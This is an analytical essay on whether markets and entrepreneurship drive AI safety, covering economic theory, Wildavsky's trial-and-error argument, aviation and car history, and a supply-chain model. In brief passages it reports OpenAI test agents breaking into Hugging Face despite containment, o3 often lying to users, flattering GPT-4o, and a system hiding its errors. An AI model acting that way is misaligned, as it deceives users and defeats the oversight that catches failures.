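# Market incentives and entrepreneurship as drivers of AI safety: arguments for and against

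## What is claimed, and the economics behind it

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from harming individuals or society. The possible harms range from a chatbot giving bad medical advice to a system that nobody can bring back under control. Private companies build almost all of the most capable systems and fund much of the safety work with money from customers and investors. This raises an old question in economics about whether the pursuit of profit makes products safer or gives firms a reason to skimp on safety.

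The arguments involve five kinds of business. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general-purpose models. A deployer builds on another company's model or uses it in its own work, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. A safety company sells testing, monitoring or similar tools meant to make other organisations' AI safer. An insurer covers the cost of possible harm in return for a premium, and may ask for precautions first. An auditor checks a developer's models or practices against a standard.

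### The claims and who holds them

The strong claim is that safety arises only where there are markets and innovation. On this view, firms learn what is safe by building and selling products, and rules written before they have that experience mostly slow their learning. The people who come closest to this view do not claim that safety arises only under these conditions.

Guillaume Verdon probably comes closest to arguing that only markets can make AI safe. Verdon, a physicist, became a leading voice of effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological growth, under the name Beff Jezos. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he argued that the market will select for AI that is reliable and does what its users want, because a business that is liable for its own product will not buy an unreliable model to put inside it. Fridman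 asked him about a proposal that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Verdon called the figure arbitrary and said that organisations would spend whatever they needed to be reliable enough to compete. But he claims only that markets are "much more efficient" than heavy-handed rules, which is weaker than claiming that nothing else works.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, takes a related position, drawing on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's argument that safety comes from trial and error. As Winter and Bullock describe it in *Radical Optionality*, Thierer would confine government to enforcing existing law and helping industry to regulate itself. The R Street Institute's *Our Gutenberg Moment*, a commentary that builds on his work, says solutions are "more likely" to come from decentralised experiment, which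 is again a claim of degree. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, emphasises investment, much of which is spent on his company's products. TechSpot quotes him as saying that pessimism scares people away from the spending that would make AI safer.

The moderate claim is that markets produce some kinds of safety, though not all, faster or at larger scale than other arrangements. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* makes this claim, conceding at the start that "markets are terrible at pricing safety" but still recommending for-profit companies as perhaps the most effective vehicle available. In Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety*, a group of venture investors makes a more optimistic case. They argue that safety creates trust and that trust lets an industry grow, citing air travel and cybersecurity as precedents. Aviation shows that safety and commerce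 can grow together, but it doesn't show that commerce made flying safe, since governments certify aircraft and license pilots.

The opposing view is that commercial pressure erodes safety, because firms that slow down to be careful lose ground to those that don't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a legal paper on frontier AI, concludes that developers are mostly putting off the problem of catastrophic risk and that competition is "driving a race to the bottom". Its evidence for this includes press reports of complaints by OpenAI employees, which are testimony and much weaker than a measurement. More than one political camp holds this view. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous*, makes the same case from the right, citing social media as a warning.

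Both positions rely on markets and law, so they overlap more than their slogans suggest. Verdon's mechanism needs liability, which legislatures and courts create. The insurance paper blames competition but proposes requiring developers to buy insurance so that private insurers will impose minimum precautions. The two sides disagree about which harms markets will address and how much help markets will need.

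### The economic terms

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review initiated by governments with more than 100 expert contributors, gives the example of AI that creates sexual images of real people without their consent. The victims bear psychological and social costs that are not included in the cost of developing the product.

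A published safety method is a public good, meaning that many can use it at once and nobody can easily exclude those who don't pay. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that filtering a model's training data can keep the model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. Once a laboratory publishes such a method, its rivals can copy it for much less than it cost to develop. Brookings' *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* describes the general problem that early inventors make later breakthroughs possible but do not collect the profit from them. A firm will still pay for methods that help its own product, but it has little reason to pay for the benefit to other firms' products and some reason to keep a good method secret.

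Information asymmetry means that the seller knows more than the buyer about how safe the product is. A developer knows which problems turned up in training and how the model performed on internal tests, and much of this information stays inside the company. Published scores do not give buyers what they are missing. In a study cited by Bengio and colleagues, researchers tuned language models to sound warmer and found them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice. The warm models scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the more reliable ones. A customer who compared the scores would have had no reason to pay extra for the safer model, and a developer who looked only at those scores would not have known which model was safer.

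Verdon answers that customers will want proof and that independent auditing firms will form to supply it. When Fridman objected that buyers lack perfect information and that some sellers act in bad faith, Verdon replied that this is why society needs free speech and free information. That reply misses the difficulty, because freedom of speech gives outsiders no right to see a company's test results.

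The last term is the alignment tax, which is the money, speed or capability given up to make a model safer. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for harmful material need extra computing power, so each answer costs a little more to produce. The tax can also be negative. For example, a model that invents fewer court cases is safer, and a law firm will pay more for it. Much of the disagreement over the strong claim is about how often the tax is negative, and for which harms.

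### Who bears the loss

The answer differs from harm to harm because the developer bears a different share of each. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident that would do $500 million of damage by one percentage point. It prevents an average of $5 million of damage a year, so society gains from it. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, the precaution is worth just $500,000 a year to the developer, which will not buy it. More generally, let *c* be the cost, *Δp* the fall in probability, *H* the harm and *s* the share of the harm that the developer bears. Society gains whenever *c* < *Δp* × *H*, but the developer acts only when *c* < *s* × *Δp* × *H*. In this example, *s* has to exceed a fifth for the developer to act. The developer can bear its share through lost sales, lawsuits, fines or a damaged reputation,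 and that share tends to shrink the further removed the people harmed are from the paying customer.

The market incentive for safety is largest when the paying customer is the one harmed. A company that buys a model and gets wrong answers loses money, notices, and can go to a competitor. Verdon has this case in mind, and his argument works well for it. Even here, though, the developer does not collect the full value of the safety it creates. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain with one developer and several competing deployers, and finds that the developer may invest too little in safety for this reason, while competition generally pushes the deployers to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. This is a theoretical result, and an investment above that level may still be too little.

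Customers also tolerate a lot from a product, because they choose it as a whole and safety is only one part of it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the example of o3, an OpenAI model that people kept using even though it often lied to them, because it was the smartest one available.

A harmful chatbot hurts its user, who may not be the one paying for it and may not feel harmed. Mowshowitz's other example is GPT-4o, a model so flattering that a vocal group of users kept demanding its return. Two anecdotes do not settle how markets behave, but they are consistent with a review by Bengio and colleagues, which reports that developers commonly train models to produce answers people rate highly and that such models sometimes learn to pander. The same review reports that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show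 signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. If the behaviour that harms those users also keeps them subscribed, the company has a financial reason not to change it.

A deepfake victim is neither a customer nor a user of the image generator, so has no purchase to withdraw, and the person who ordered the image got what he wanted. Verdon compares the market to the breeding of wolves into dogs, in that people keep running the systems that are useful to them and drop the rest. He adds that people "won't assign capital to things that have negative utility to them". Because this selection depends on usefulness to the people paying, it also favours an image generator that is useful to its buyer and ruinous to someone else. Pressure on the developer then has to come from law or public anger, and the law is hard to apply because responsibility is spread over the developer, the maker of the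 app and the person who typed the request.

A developer has too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, even though it would be harmed too, because its own loss would be a tiny fraction of the total and it can't pay out more than it owns. Prevention is also a public good, because a developer that averts a disaster protects competitors and billions of strangers who pay it nothing. And customers would not have a series of smaller failures to learn from before the catastrophe.

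The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues in a forum comment that a safety externality makes a race much worse, but that people can race recklessly even when the risk is entirely their own. His model is the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid whether or not they win. Rivals waste resources in such an auction, and they waste more when the prize is larger. So even a rule that made developers bear the full cost of their accidents might not make them cautious if the reward for coming first were large enough.

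The share of a risk that the firm bears can change. OpenAI reported that agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* claims that companies have since had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security. If so, a visible accident can turn part of a diffuse risk into an ordinary business cost, but only for the kinds of accident that give a warning first.

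### Barak's division

In *Thoughts on AI safety*, a write-up of a lecture to his students, the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes classifying risks by how much the normal workings of the free market and improving technology reduce or increase them. This involves asking whether safety serves the economic interest of whoever controls the model, conflicts with it, or is unrelated to it. It also involves asking whether a more capable system lowers the risk, raises it, or leaves it unchanged. The strong claim treats "markets and innovation" as one force, but it helps to consider them separately.

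Barak does not classify every risk, but his examples can be roughly sorted. He mentions fatal crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. Carmakers want to prevent crashes, and better technology should help, so ordinary business favours safety on both questions. Unfair automated decisions are harder to address. He cites COMPAS, a program that scores defendants for bail decisions, and research showing that some standards of fairness conflict with maximising profit. Defendants do not buy the program, so they are in much the same position as the deepfake victim.

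On misuse, Barak thinks greater capability helps defenders as well as attackers. For example, a tool that finds holes in software can help a company patch them. He grants that some cases favour the attacker, such as instructions for a bomb, but doubts that AI will widen access to dangerous information more than the internet did. Developers have since become less sure. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A firm that competes by making its model more capable therefore reduces wrong answers, but the same investment may increase the risk of misuse.

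### Market failure and the evidence on voluntary measures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches much the same conclusion in its passage on market failure. Bengio and colleagues write that private actors have fewer incentives to invest in preventing a harm when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. They add that a developer who holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor, and that governments face a similar trade-off when they see AI as a contest between countries. They consider it unclear whether existing liability law can cope. The passage is cautiously worded (market dynamics "may" create a mismatch) and does not estimate how much these incentives reduce safety.

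Firms do act on safety without being forced to. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which set out what a developer will do if a model reaches some dangerous level of ability. The extra safeguards introduced that year suggest that these frameworks can influence decisions. The frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, and give less attention to non-consensual intimate imagery. This focus is strange if customer demand is the motive, because customers have the least influence over catastrophic risks. Firms must have some other motive, perhaps fear of regulation or the convictions of their leaders.

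Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence that the measures work over the long term. The frameworks rarely state an acceptable risk as a number, as the aviation and nuclear power industries do, and no standard outside audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework. One study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. There is no better evidence yet for compulsion. Bengio and colleagues, whose review covers research published before December 2025, judge it too early to assess in detail how new legal requirements in the European Union, South Korea and California will affect company practice or actual harm.

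## The argument that safety comes from trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, the political scientist on whom Thierer draws, makes the fullest case for letting firms experiment first. In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, which covers subjects including chemicals, nuclear reactors and the human body, he argues that taking risks makes life safer and that a society which refuses to take them ends up in more danger.

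### Wildavsky's argument

Wildavsky distinguishes two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it, usually through a central authority that forbids a product until it is shown to be safe. Resilience means coping with harms once they appear, learning from them and recovering. He calls anticipation "trial without error" because it allows an experiment only with a guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

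The case for resilience starts with how little regulators know about future dangers. In an entry for Econlib, an online economics library, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky write that anticipation works only if regulators know what harm to expect, how probable it is and which remedy would work, and regulators rarely know all three. In *Aaron Wildavsky*, a broadcast interview from Social Thought, he recalled looking for anything important that people had predicted in his lifetime and finding nothing. He gave AIDS as an example of an unforeseen hazard. He thought that most of the dangers people do predict turn out to be mild or imaginary, and that guarding against them uses up money that will be needed later for a real one.

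The same thing also tends to both protect and endanger people, so banning it removes a protection along with a hazard. Chlorine in drinking water forms a weak carcinogen, but it kills germs that are much more dangerous. Walter Olson's review of the book in Reason, *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, adds that needless precautions make air tickets more expensive and so lead more people to drive.

Hazards that nobody can list beforehand have to be discovered through experience. Wildavsky wants many people and firms to do this in small ways, so that most failures stay small and others can copy whatever works. Under what he calls the rule of sacrifice, a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. Wildavsky (1979) had already applied this reasoning to new technology in *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island.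 He argued that first models are rarely reliable, and that if development stops there, people have fewer mistakes to learn from and more errors stay uncorrected.

The last step in the argument is that "richer is safer", in Wildavsky's phrase, because a society can use wealth, knowledge and organisation against dangers that nobody expected. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, recounts his comparison of the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one in Managua the following year, which killed thousands. Econlib's entry quotes an estimate by the liability scholar Peter Huber that a 15 percent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. On this view, a rule that blocks a trial leaves the hazard undiscovered and also makes society poorer, and so less able to repair whatever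 goes wrong next.

"Richer is safer" is the weakest part of the argument. Rich countries do have better safety records, but they also have more inspectors, building codes and public health services, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these from those of income. Los Angeles, for example, had earthquake rules for its buildings as well as money. Wildavsky also reasons that society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, so the benefits of new things must exceed their dangers. The sociologist James Short disputes this in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), pointing out that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that governments helped to lower death rates by monitoring public health. Such monitoring is a form of anticipation, but it is part of the safety record that Wildavsky credits to resilience.

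Short also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across a whole society but says little about who gets which, even though the people harmed by an error are often not the ones who benefit from the trial. He adds that Wildavsky assumes firms' short-term interests fit the kind of trial and error that improves safety. Short says empirical studies have seldom supported this assumption, whether about firms, governments or unions.

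### Where Wildavsky accepts prevention

In the interview, Wildavsky does support prevention when we know what will happen, how and when, and have a remedy that is no worse than the disease, as with public health measures. Short likewise reads the book as favoring anticipation only when people can both predict the danger and know what to do about it, and as preferring to rely mostly on resilience when either kind of knowledge is missing.

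The 1979 letter sets a looser test. In it he calls for a balance of the two strategies and would guard against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils, leaving the rest until they occur. A poorly understood danger with enormous stakes, such as an AI catastrophe, qualifies for prevention under the letter but not under the later standard.

His treatment of genetic engineering suggests which way he would have leaned. He favored going ahead because, he said, the benefits were immense and even the critics agreed that a disaster from releasing engineered organisms was unlikely. Nobody, he added, had so much as caught a cold from one. This reasoning is hard to apply to AI because many of the critics, including some who build the systems, do not agree that disaster is unlikely.

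### The argument applied to AI

Thierer turns Wildavsky's preference into a rule about the burden of proof. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), written before ChatGPT's release, he contrasts two starting points for the law. Under the precautionary principle, a developer must show that a product is safe before releasing it. Under what he calls permissionless innovation, the developer may release it without that proof, and the law responds to any harm through lawsuits, recalls and consumer protection. He prefers permissionless innovation because he expects most failures of algorithms to be mundane and hard to foresee. Rules written in advance may forbid harmless products and still miss the real problem.

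Thierer makes exceptions for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons qualify, and perhaps some police profiling. How far the exceptions reach depends on how the "or" is read. If any one item is enough, they include self-driving cars and medical chatbots, and the default covers much less than he suggests. If a harm must be probable and immediate as well as catastrophic, they leave out the disasters that worry people most. He also expects critics to prove their case with a cost-benefit analysis, which is hard to do for a harm that has never happened.

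*Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, applies the argument more directly. It criticises SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, for assuming that a government committee could choose the right safety measures. It also uses the rule of sacrifice to argue for open-source AI, on the grounds that parts of a system have to face risks. Open release does let many outsiders find flaws. But the rule of sacrifice needs failures that stay in one part, and as Short notes, backups help only if they don't fail together. When hundreds of deployers build on one model, a flaw in that model reaches all of them. Nobody can stop such a trial, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

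Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, compares AI to aviation in the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*. He says that airliners took decades of fine-tuning to become very safe, and that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. He thinks nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system, so declaring it unsafe is naive. TIME's editors inserted a note saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind today's aviation safety.

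LeCun's comparison with jet aircraft supports pure trial and error less than it first appears to. He says it would have been stupid to build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it and send it off untested. He therefore assumes that engineers will test before they sell and will recognize a failed test. Critics worry that neither is guaranteed for AI.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, acknowledges that people died while engineers learned by trial and error. *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published by The Roots of Progress, describes early cars without seat belts or turn signals, and X-ray technicians who lost their hands to radiation from unshielded machines. Engineers learned from such disasters, and Crawford calls this a reliable path to safety whose only problem was that people had to die first. By "solutionism" he means admitting the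 risks and working on fixes, rather than dismissing the risks or trying to halt the technology. Crawford thinks excessive caution has stunted nuclear power and delayed medical treatments. Yet he also regards the shift towards testing before release as progress, so his view of trial and error differs considerably from Thierer's.

### Aircraft and cars

LeCun is right about the outcome, since the chance of dying on an airline flight is now far less than a tenth of what it was in the 1960s. But the way flying became safer gives less support to the strong claim, as the first jet airliner shows. The British de Havilland Comet entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them to address several suspected causes and resumed flights in March. In April another broke up, killing 21. Government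 researchers then put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank, pressurised it repeatedly to simulate flights, and found that metal fatigue was cracking the cabin.

The airline learned very little from the January crash because it had not found the cause. A state laboratory found it later, and the findings became public, so rival manufacturers could use them. De Havilland bore the losses from the error, while Boeing and Douglas went on to dominate the jet market. Commercial pressure worked both for and against safety. Passengers avoid aircraft that crash, which gives airlines a strong reason to fix them, but an airline with an idle fleet also has a strong reason to resume flying before anyone is sure the aircraft are safe.

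Cars give Wildavsky better support. In the United States about 24 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the early 1920s, about 5 in 1960 and just over 1 in 2012. The federal government has set minimum standards for vehicle parts since the mid-1960s, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). So the death rate fell almost fivefold before these standards existed and a little over fourfold afterwards. But carmakers were not responsible for all of the earlier fall, because in those years governments also built better roads, put up traffic lights and licensed drivers, and surgeons got better at saving the injured.

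The three-point seat belt is a clear example of a company improving safety before any regulator asked it to. Volvo introduced the belt in 1959, using a design by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and let other carmakers use the patent. But seat belts became universal in new American cars only after the federal government required them from 1968, and even in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore one. Use rose after states began to pass laws requiring drivers to wear them.

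In *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, Charles Kahane (2015) of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator, estimated how many lives were saved by nearly every life-saving technology that carmakers introduced from about 1960. The combined total was 613,501 by 2012, including more than 330,000 saved by seat belts, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

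This total measures the effect of the equipment, whoever was responsible for installing it, so it doesn't show how much credit belongs to makers or to regulators. It also begins several years before the federal standards, though people often quote it as a success of regulation. Estimating each share would require knowing what carmakers would have fitted without the rules, and how much later. Olson argues that safety has little to do with how busy regulators are, and says that nobody can see the influence of the federal safety agencies on a graph of workplace or household injuries. Such a graph has no comparison group, so it can't show that the agencies did nothing. For seat belts, at least, dividing the credit would be misleading, because saving lives on this scale took both a company to invent the belt and governments to make people install and wear it.

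### Errors too large to learn from

Wildavsky's argument depends on accidents leaving nearly everyone alive to learn from them, as even the worst accidents in aviation and motoring did. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) considers technologies for which this might not hold. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, he asks whether science will one day discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity, for example by making a pandemic. He thinks people are likely to find such recipes eventually under present institutions, and that far more capable AI would help them do so sooner. He admits that he is relying largely on a scientist's intuition about how much remains undiscovered in the physical world.

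Even a planned trial can turn out much larger than the people running it intended. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and more than a thousand people suffered serious radiation exposure. Humanity survived, and the designers learned something from the error.

Wildavsky's reply to arguments of this type is that if the smallest probability of an irreversible disaster outweighs everything else, no trial is ever permissible, because someone can always imagine a disaster. He adds that doing nothing has risks too. This reply works against a critic who would accept no risk at all, but it is much weaker against one who puts the probability at several percent and can describe how the harm would come about. The two sides then have to argue about the probability,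 which a general preference for trial and error doesn't settle.

Defenders of experiment also argue that fears about AI are probably exaggerated, because people feared the printing press, railways and computers, all of which turned out well. This list suffers from survivorship bias, since it leaves out technologies that people were right to fear, such as airships for mass transport, some pesticides and some food additives. A defender of Wildavsky could reply that he relies on the overall rise in life expectancy, which reflects the failures as well as the successes. That is a good answer for harms of ordinary size, but it fails for the largest ones, because a civilisation that had destroyed itself would leave no one to record the deaths.

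### The exchange over Cowen's essay

The economist Tyler Cowen makes the boldest version of the argument from ignorance. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) says that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as a distant possibility. He adds that the long calm Americans have lived in is ending anyway, that waiting might hand the lead to China, and that "we should take the plunge". In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, an interview summary posted the same month, Cowen (2023) complains that worried people are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. He still supports research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend,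 and has funded some of it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, calls Cowen's argument the safe uncertainty fallacy. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he reduces it to two steps: we have no idea what will happen, therefore it will be fine. He then considers three better versions. Cowen may mean that inventions almost never destroy humanity, so the burden is on the pessimists. Alexander answers that one could equally count how often a more intelligent species has replaced its ancestor, and get a rate near 100 percent. Cowen may instead mean that extinction is one outcome among a hundred. Alexander replies that if a giant alien ship were approaching Earth, thinking up more harmless reasons for its visit would not make it safer. Or Cowen may mean that a danger without proof counts as zero. Alexander says this is false, and cites the early assurances that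 there was no evidence of the coronavirus spreading between people.

Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't support a low probability. But his own rule of assigning 50 percent under total uncertainty has a similar defect. It gives "extinction" and "no extinction" equal weight because they are two possibilities, right after he explains why counting possibilities is a bad method. He also doesn't address the claim in Cowen's essay that standing still is impossible, which doesn't depend on a probability.

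Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, draws on both history and China in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, because Cowen had complained that earlier replies, including Alexander's, ignored them. He agrees that advanced AI is coming and that the United States must stay ahead of China. But he expects advanced AI to be the most powerful weapon anyone has built, and he argues from the near-accidents of the Cold War that such weapons need reliable control. He adds that, when he wrote, nobody had a convincing technical plan for controlling AI systems more capable than people. He also points out that Cowen had wrongly dismissed rapid AI progress as impossible to forecast, and that several people who had forecast it correctly were now worried about control.

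That last point is only suggestive, because someone can be good at predicting how capable a system will be and poor at predicting what it will do. The rest of the reply is stronger, because it shows that even if standing still is impossible, a society still has to decide how carefully to build the technology. Aschenbrenner proposed a very large research effort on alignment, which he thought private money could pay for, and an agreement among the main laboratories to let independent auditors test each powerful model before release.

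Wildavsky would have had his own reason to hesitate over Cowen's conclusion, because he recommended many small trials with room to recover between them, and the plunge Cowen favors is a single large trial.

### Which AI harms fit

Trial and error makes a product safer when each error is small enough to survive, somebody notices it and can repair the damage, and an investigator can trace its cause. The maker also needs a reason to act on the findings. AI harms vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

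An invented court case in a legal brief meets every condition. A judge or an opposing lawyer looks it up, the law firm complains, and the developer can change the model. Faulty computer code is similar as long as it isn't running anything dangerous. Firms learn from errors like these by selling their products, and a regulator who tried to list them all in advance would do worse.

Unfair decisions are harder to see. A defendant who receives a bad score from a program cannot tell whether the program is biased, because the pattern shows only when someone compares thousands of cases. The loneliness that may follow from heavy use of a companion app builds up over months and has many other possible causes. In both cases the systems are already in use, but without data that companies hold, nobody can tell whether they are causing harm. By contrast, the victim of a deepfake notices the harm at once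 and the cause is obvious, but copies of the image spread and nobody can retrieve them.

Failures of control can still be small. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, people noticed, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own systems. Developers can learn from such an event, but the lesson applies to more capable systems only if they fail in similar and equally visible ways. If a system could hide its errors, developers would lose the evidence that trial and error depends on.

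A biological attack carried out with a model's help would meet almost none of the conditions for trial and error to work, since a great many people could die before anyone traced the model's part in it. Wildavsky might have accepted prevention here, because people know what the harm would look like and developers already have partial remedies, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, that cost far less than an attack would.

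Neither of his strategies works for permanent loss of control over a highly capable system. Anticipation requires a remedy, which nobody has yet, and resilience requires that people survive the error. The remaining option is to test the system under containment before it is released, much as LeCun took for granted that jets are tested before they carry passengers. Containment can also fail, since the agents that reached Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

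## How customer demand pays for safety, and where it does not

A developer that learns of a fault from its users still needs a reason to spend money to fix it. The most direct reason is that customers will pay more for the repaired product, or leave if it isn't fixed. The strength of this incentive depends on how much a failure costs the buyer and whether the developer earns back what it spends.

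### A model of the supply chain

The running example in Tsoy's supply-chain model is competing travel agencies that each offer customers a chatbot built on the same provider's AI model. The chatbot cuts the agencies' costs, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider bears none of this loss directly.

The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each deployer then bargains with the provider over the access fee, decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally decides how much to sell. Accidents add this amount to a deployer's cost for every unit it sells:

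b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *k* is the number of safety examples that a deployer collects for itself, and *n* is the number that the provider collects for everyone. The exponent *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 and discounts the provider's examples, which are less relevant to a travel agency than the agency's own. If *ρ* is one half, 1,600 of the provider's examples help a deployer as much as 40 of its own. The parameter *β* sets how quickly accidents become rarer as examples accumulate, and *b* is what accidents would cost the deployer, in lost business or fines, without extra training.

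A deployer keeps adding examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. That gives

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The new symbols are *λ*, the price a deployer pays for one more example, and *A*, which measures how sharply the deployer's profit falls when its cost per unit rises. *A* therefore depends on the size of the market and how hard the deployers compete. *k_m* is the total protection a deployer wants, whoever supplies it, and k* is the amount the deployer adds to what the provider has already supplied.

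Suppose *β* is 1 and *bA/λ* is 10,000, so *k_m* is the square root of 10,000, or 100. If the provider's training is worth 40 to each deployer, each deployer adds 60. If the provider raises its contribution to 70, the deployers cut theirs to 30, and the finished products are as safe as before. Customers get a safer product only once the provider contributes more than 100, and by then the deployers add nothing.

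With the same numbers, the provider may invest too little. When *ρ* is one half, going from 40 to 70 takes 3,300 more examples and saves each of the five deployers 30 examples, or 150 in total. If the provider can generate examples at a thirtieth of a deployer's cost, it spends the equivalent of 110 to save the deployers 150, a net gain for the industry. But the provider earns only what it recovers in fees. If the two sides split the savings evenly under a flat subscription, it gets 75 for its 110 and doesn't invest. The deployers would pay the difference if they acted together, but each bargains alone.

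In this range, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but does not reduce safety, because deployers make up the shortfall. It reduces safety only if a provider that kept the whole gain would have gone past 100.

Competition between deployers has the opposite effect. With five deployers whose products are moderately good substitutes (Tsoy's *γ*, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for interchangeable ones, is 0.5) and *β* still at 1, each deployer aims for a safety level about 53 percent above the one that would maximise the industry's joint profit. This is because a safer product wins customers from rivals, which raises the firm's own profit considerably but adds nothing to the industry's. This supports the moderate claim, since rivalry between deployers raises safety here. But adding more rivals can lower it. Going from two deployers to five reduces each one's target by about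 17 percent, because each sells less and has less profit to protect.

The market level is also only about 3 percent below the one that maximises what Tsoy calls market welfare. This measure counts only the firms' profits and the value customers get from their purchases, not the harm that accidents do to customers. An appendix to the paper adds this harm. If customers' uncompensated losses are as large as the deployers' own, and training can remove them, the best level in the example is about 139 and the market falls 28 percent short. Harm to bystanders would widen the gap in the same way.

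Tsoy restricts the model to smaller errors that become steadily rarer as training data grows. It leaves out catastrophes, so it does not support the idea that customers will pay for protection against a disaster. It also includes no data on how large *b* is for any real deployer, and the amount of safety that demand produces in practice depends mostly on that number. If buyers don't notice a fault, or notice it but stay, *b* is close to zero and demand produces almost no safety.

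### When the safer model sells better

The best example of demand paying for safety is the training method behind ChatGPT. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to continue text, so it might answer a question with more questions. In early 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Contractors wrote examples of good answers and then ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

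People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The InstructGPT models were also safer in some ways. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, they made things up about half as often (21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3). When asked to be respectful, they produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers. The final stage of training took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3, not counting the contractors' wages. OpenAI made these models the default for its business customers in 2022 and used much the same method for ChatGPT later that year.

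The alignment tax on InstructGPT was negative, because buyers would pay far more for the improvement than it cost. There was also some tax in the ordinary sense, since InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests and OpenAI had to mix the original kind of training back in to recover most of the loss. Researchers at Anthropic found in the same year that feedback training lowered the test scores of small models but raised those of large ones, so this tax can become negative as models grow.

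Customer demand can also support one kind of safety but not another in the same model. When users told InstructGPT to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3, because OpenAI's training had made it better at following instructions, including bad ones. Conversely, when Anthropic's researchers rewarded a model for being harmless, it tended to become evasive, which doesn't help a customer with a reasonable question. A model is worth more to a user if it does what that user wants, so a developer needs some other commercial reason to make it refuse some users in order to protect other people.

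### What buyers say and what they buy

Anthropic is the obvious company to look at for evidence that customers will pay for safety. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* says the company has a reputation as the most cautious in AI, and it has grown quickly by selling to businesses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2023) that many early customers were large companies that cared a lot about the model not doing anything unpredictable or making facts up. This kind of safety has a negative tax, meaning that it brings in more than it costs.

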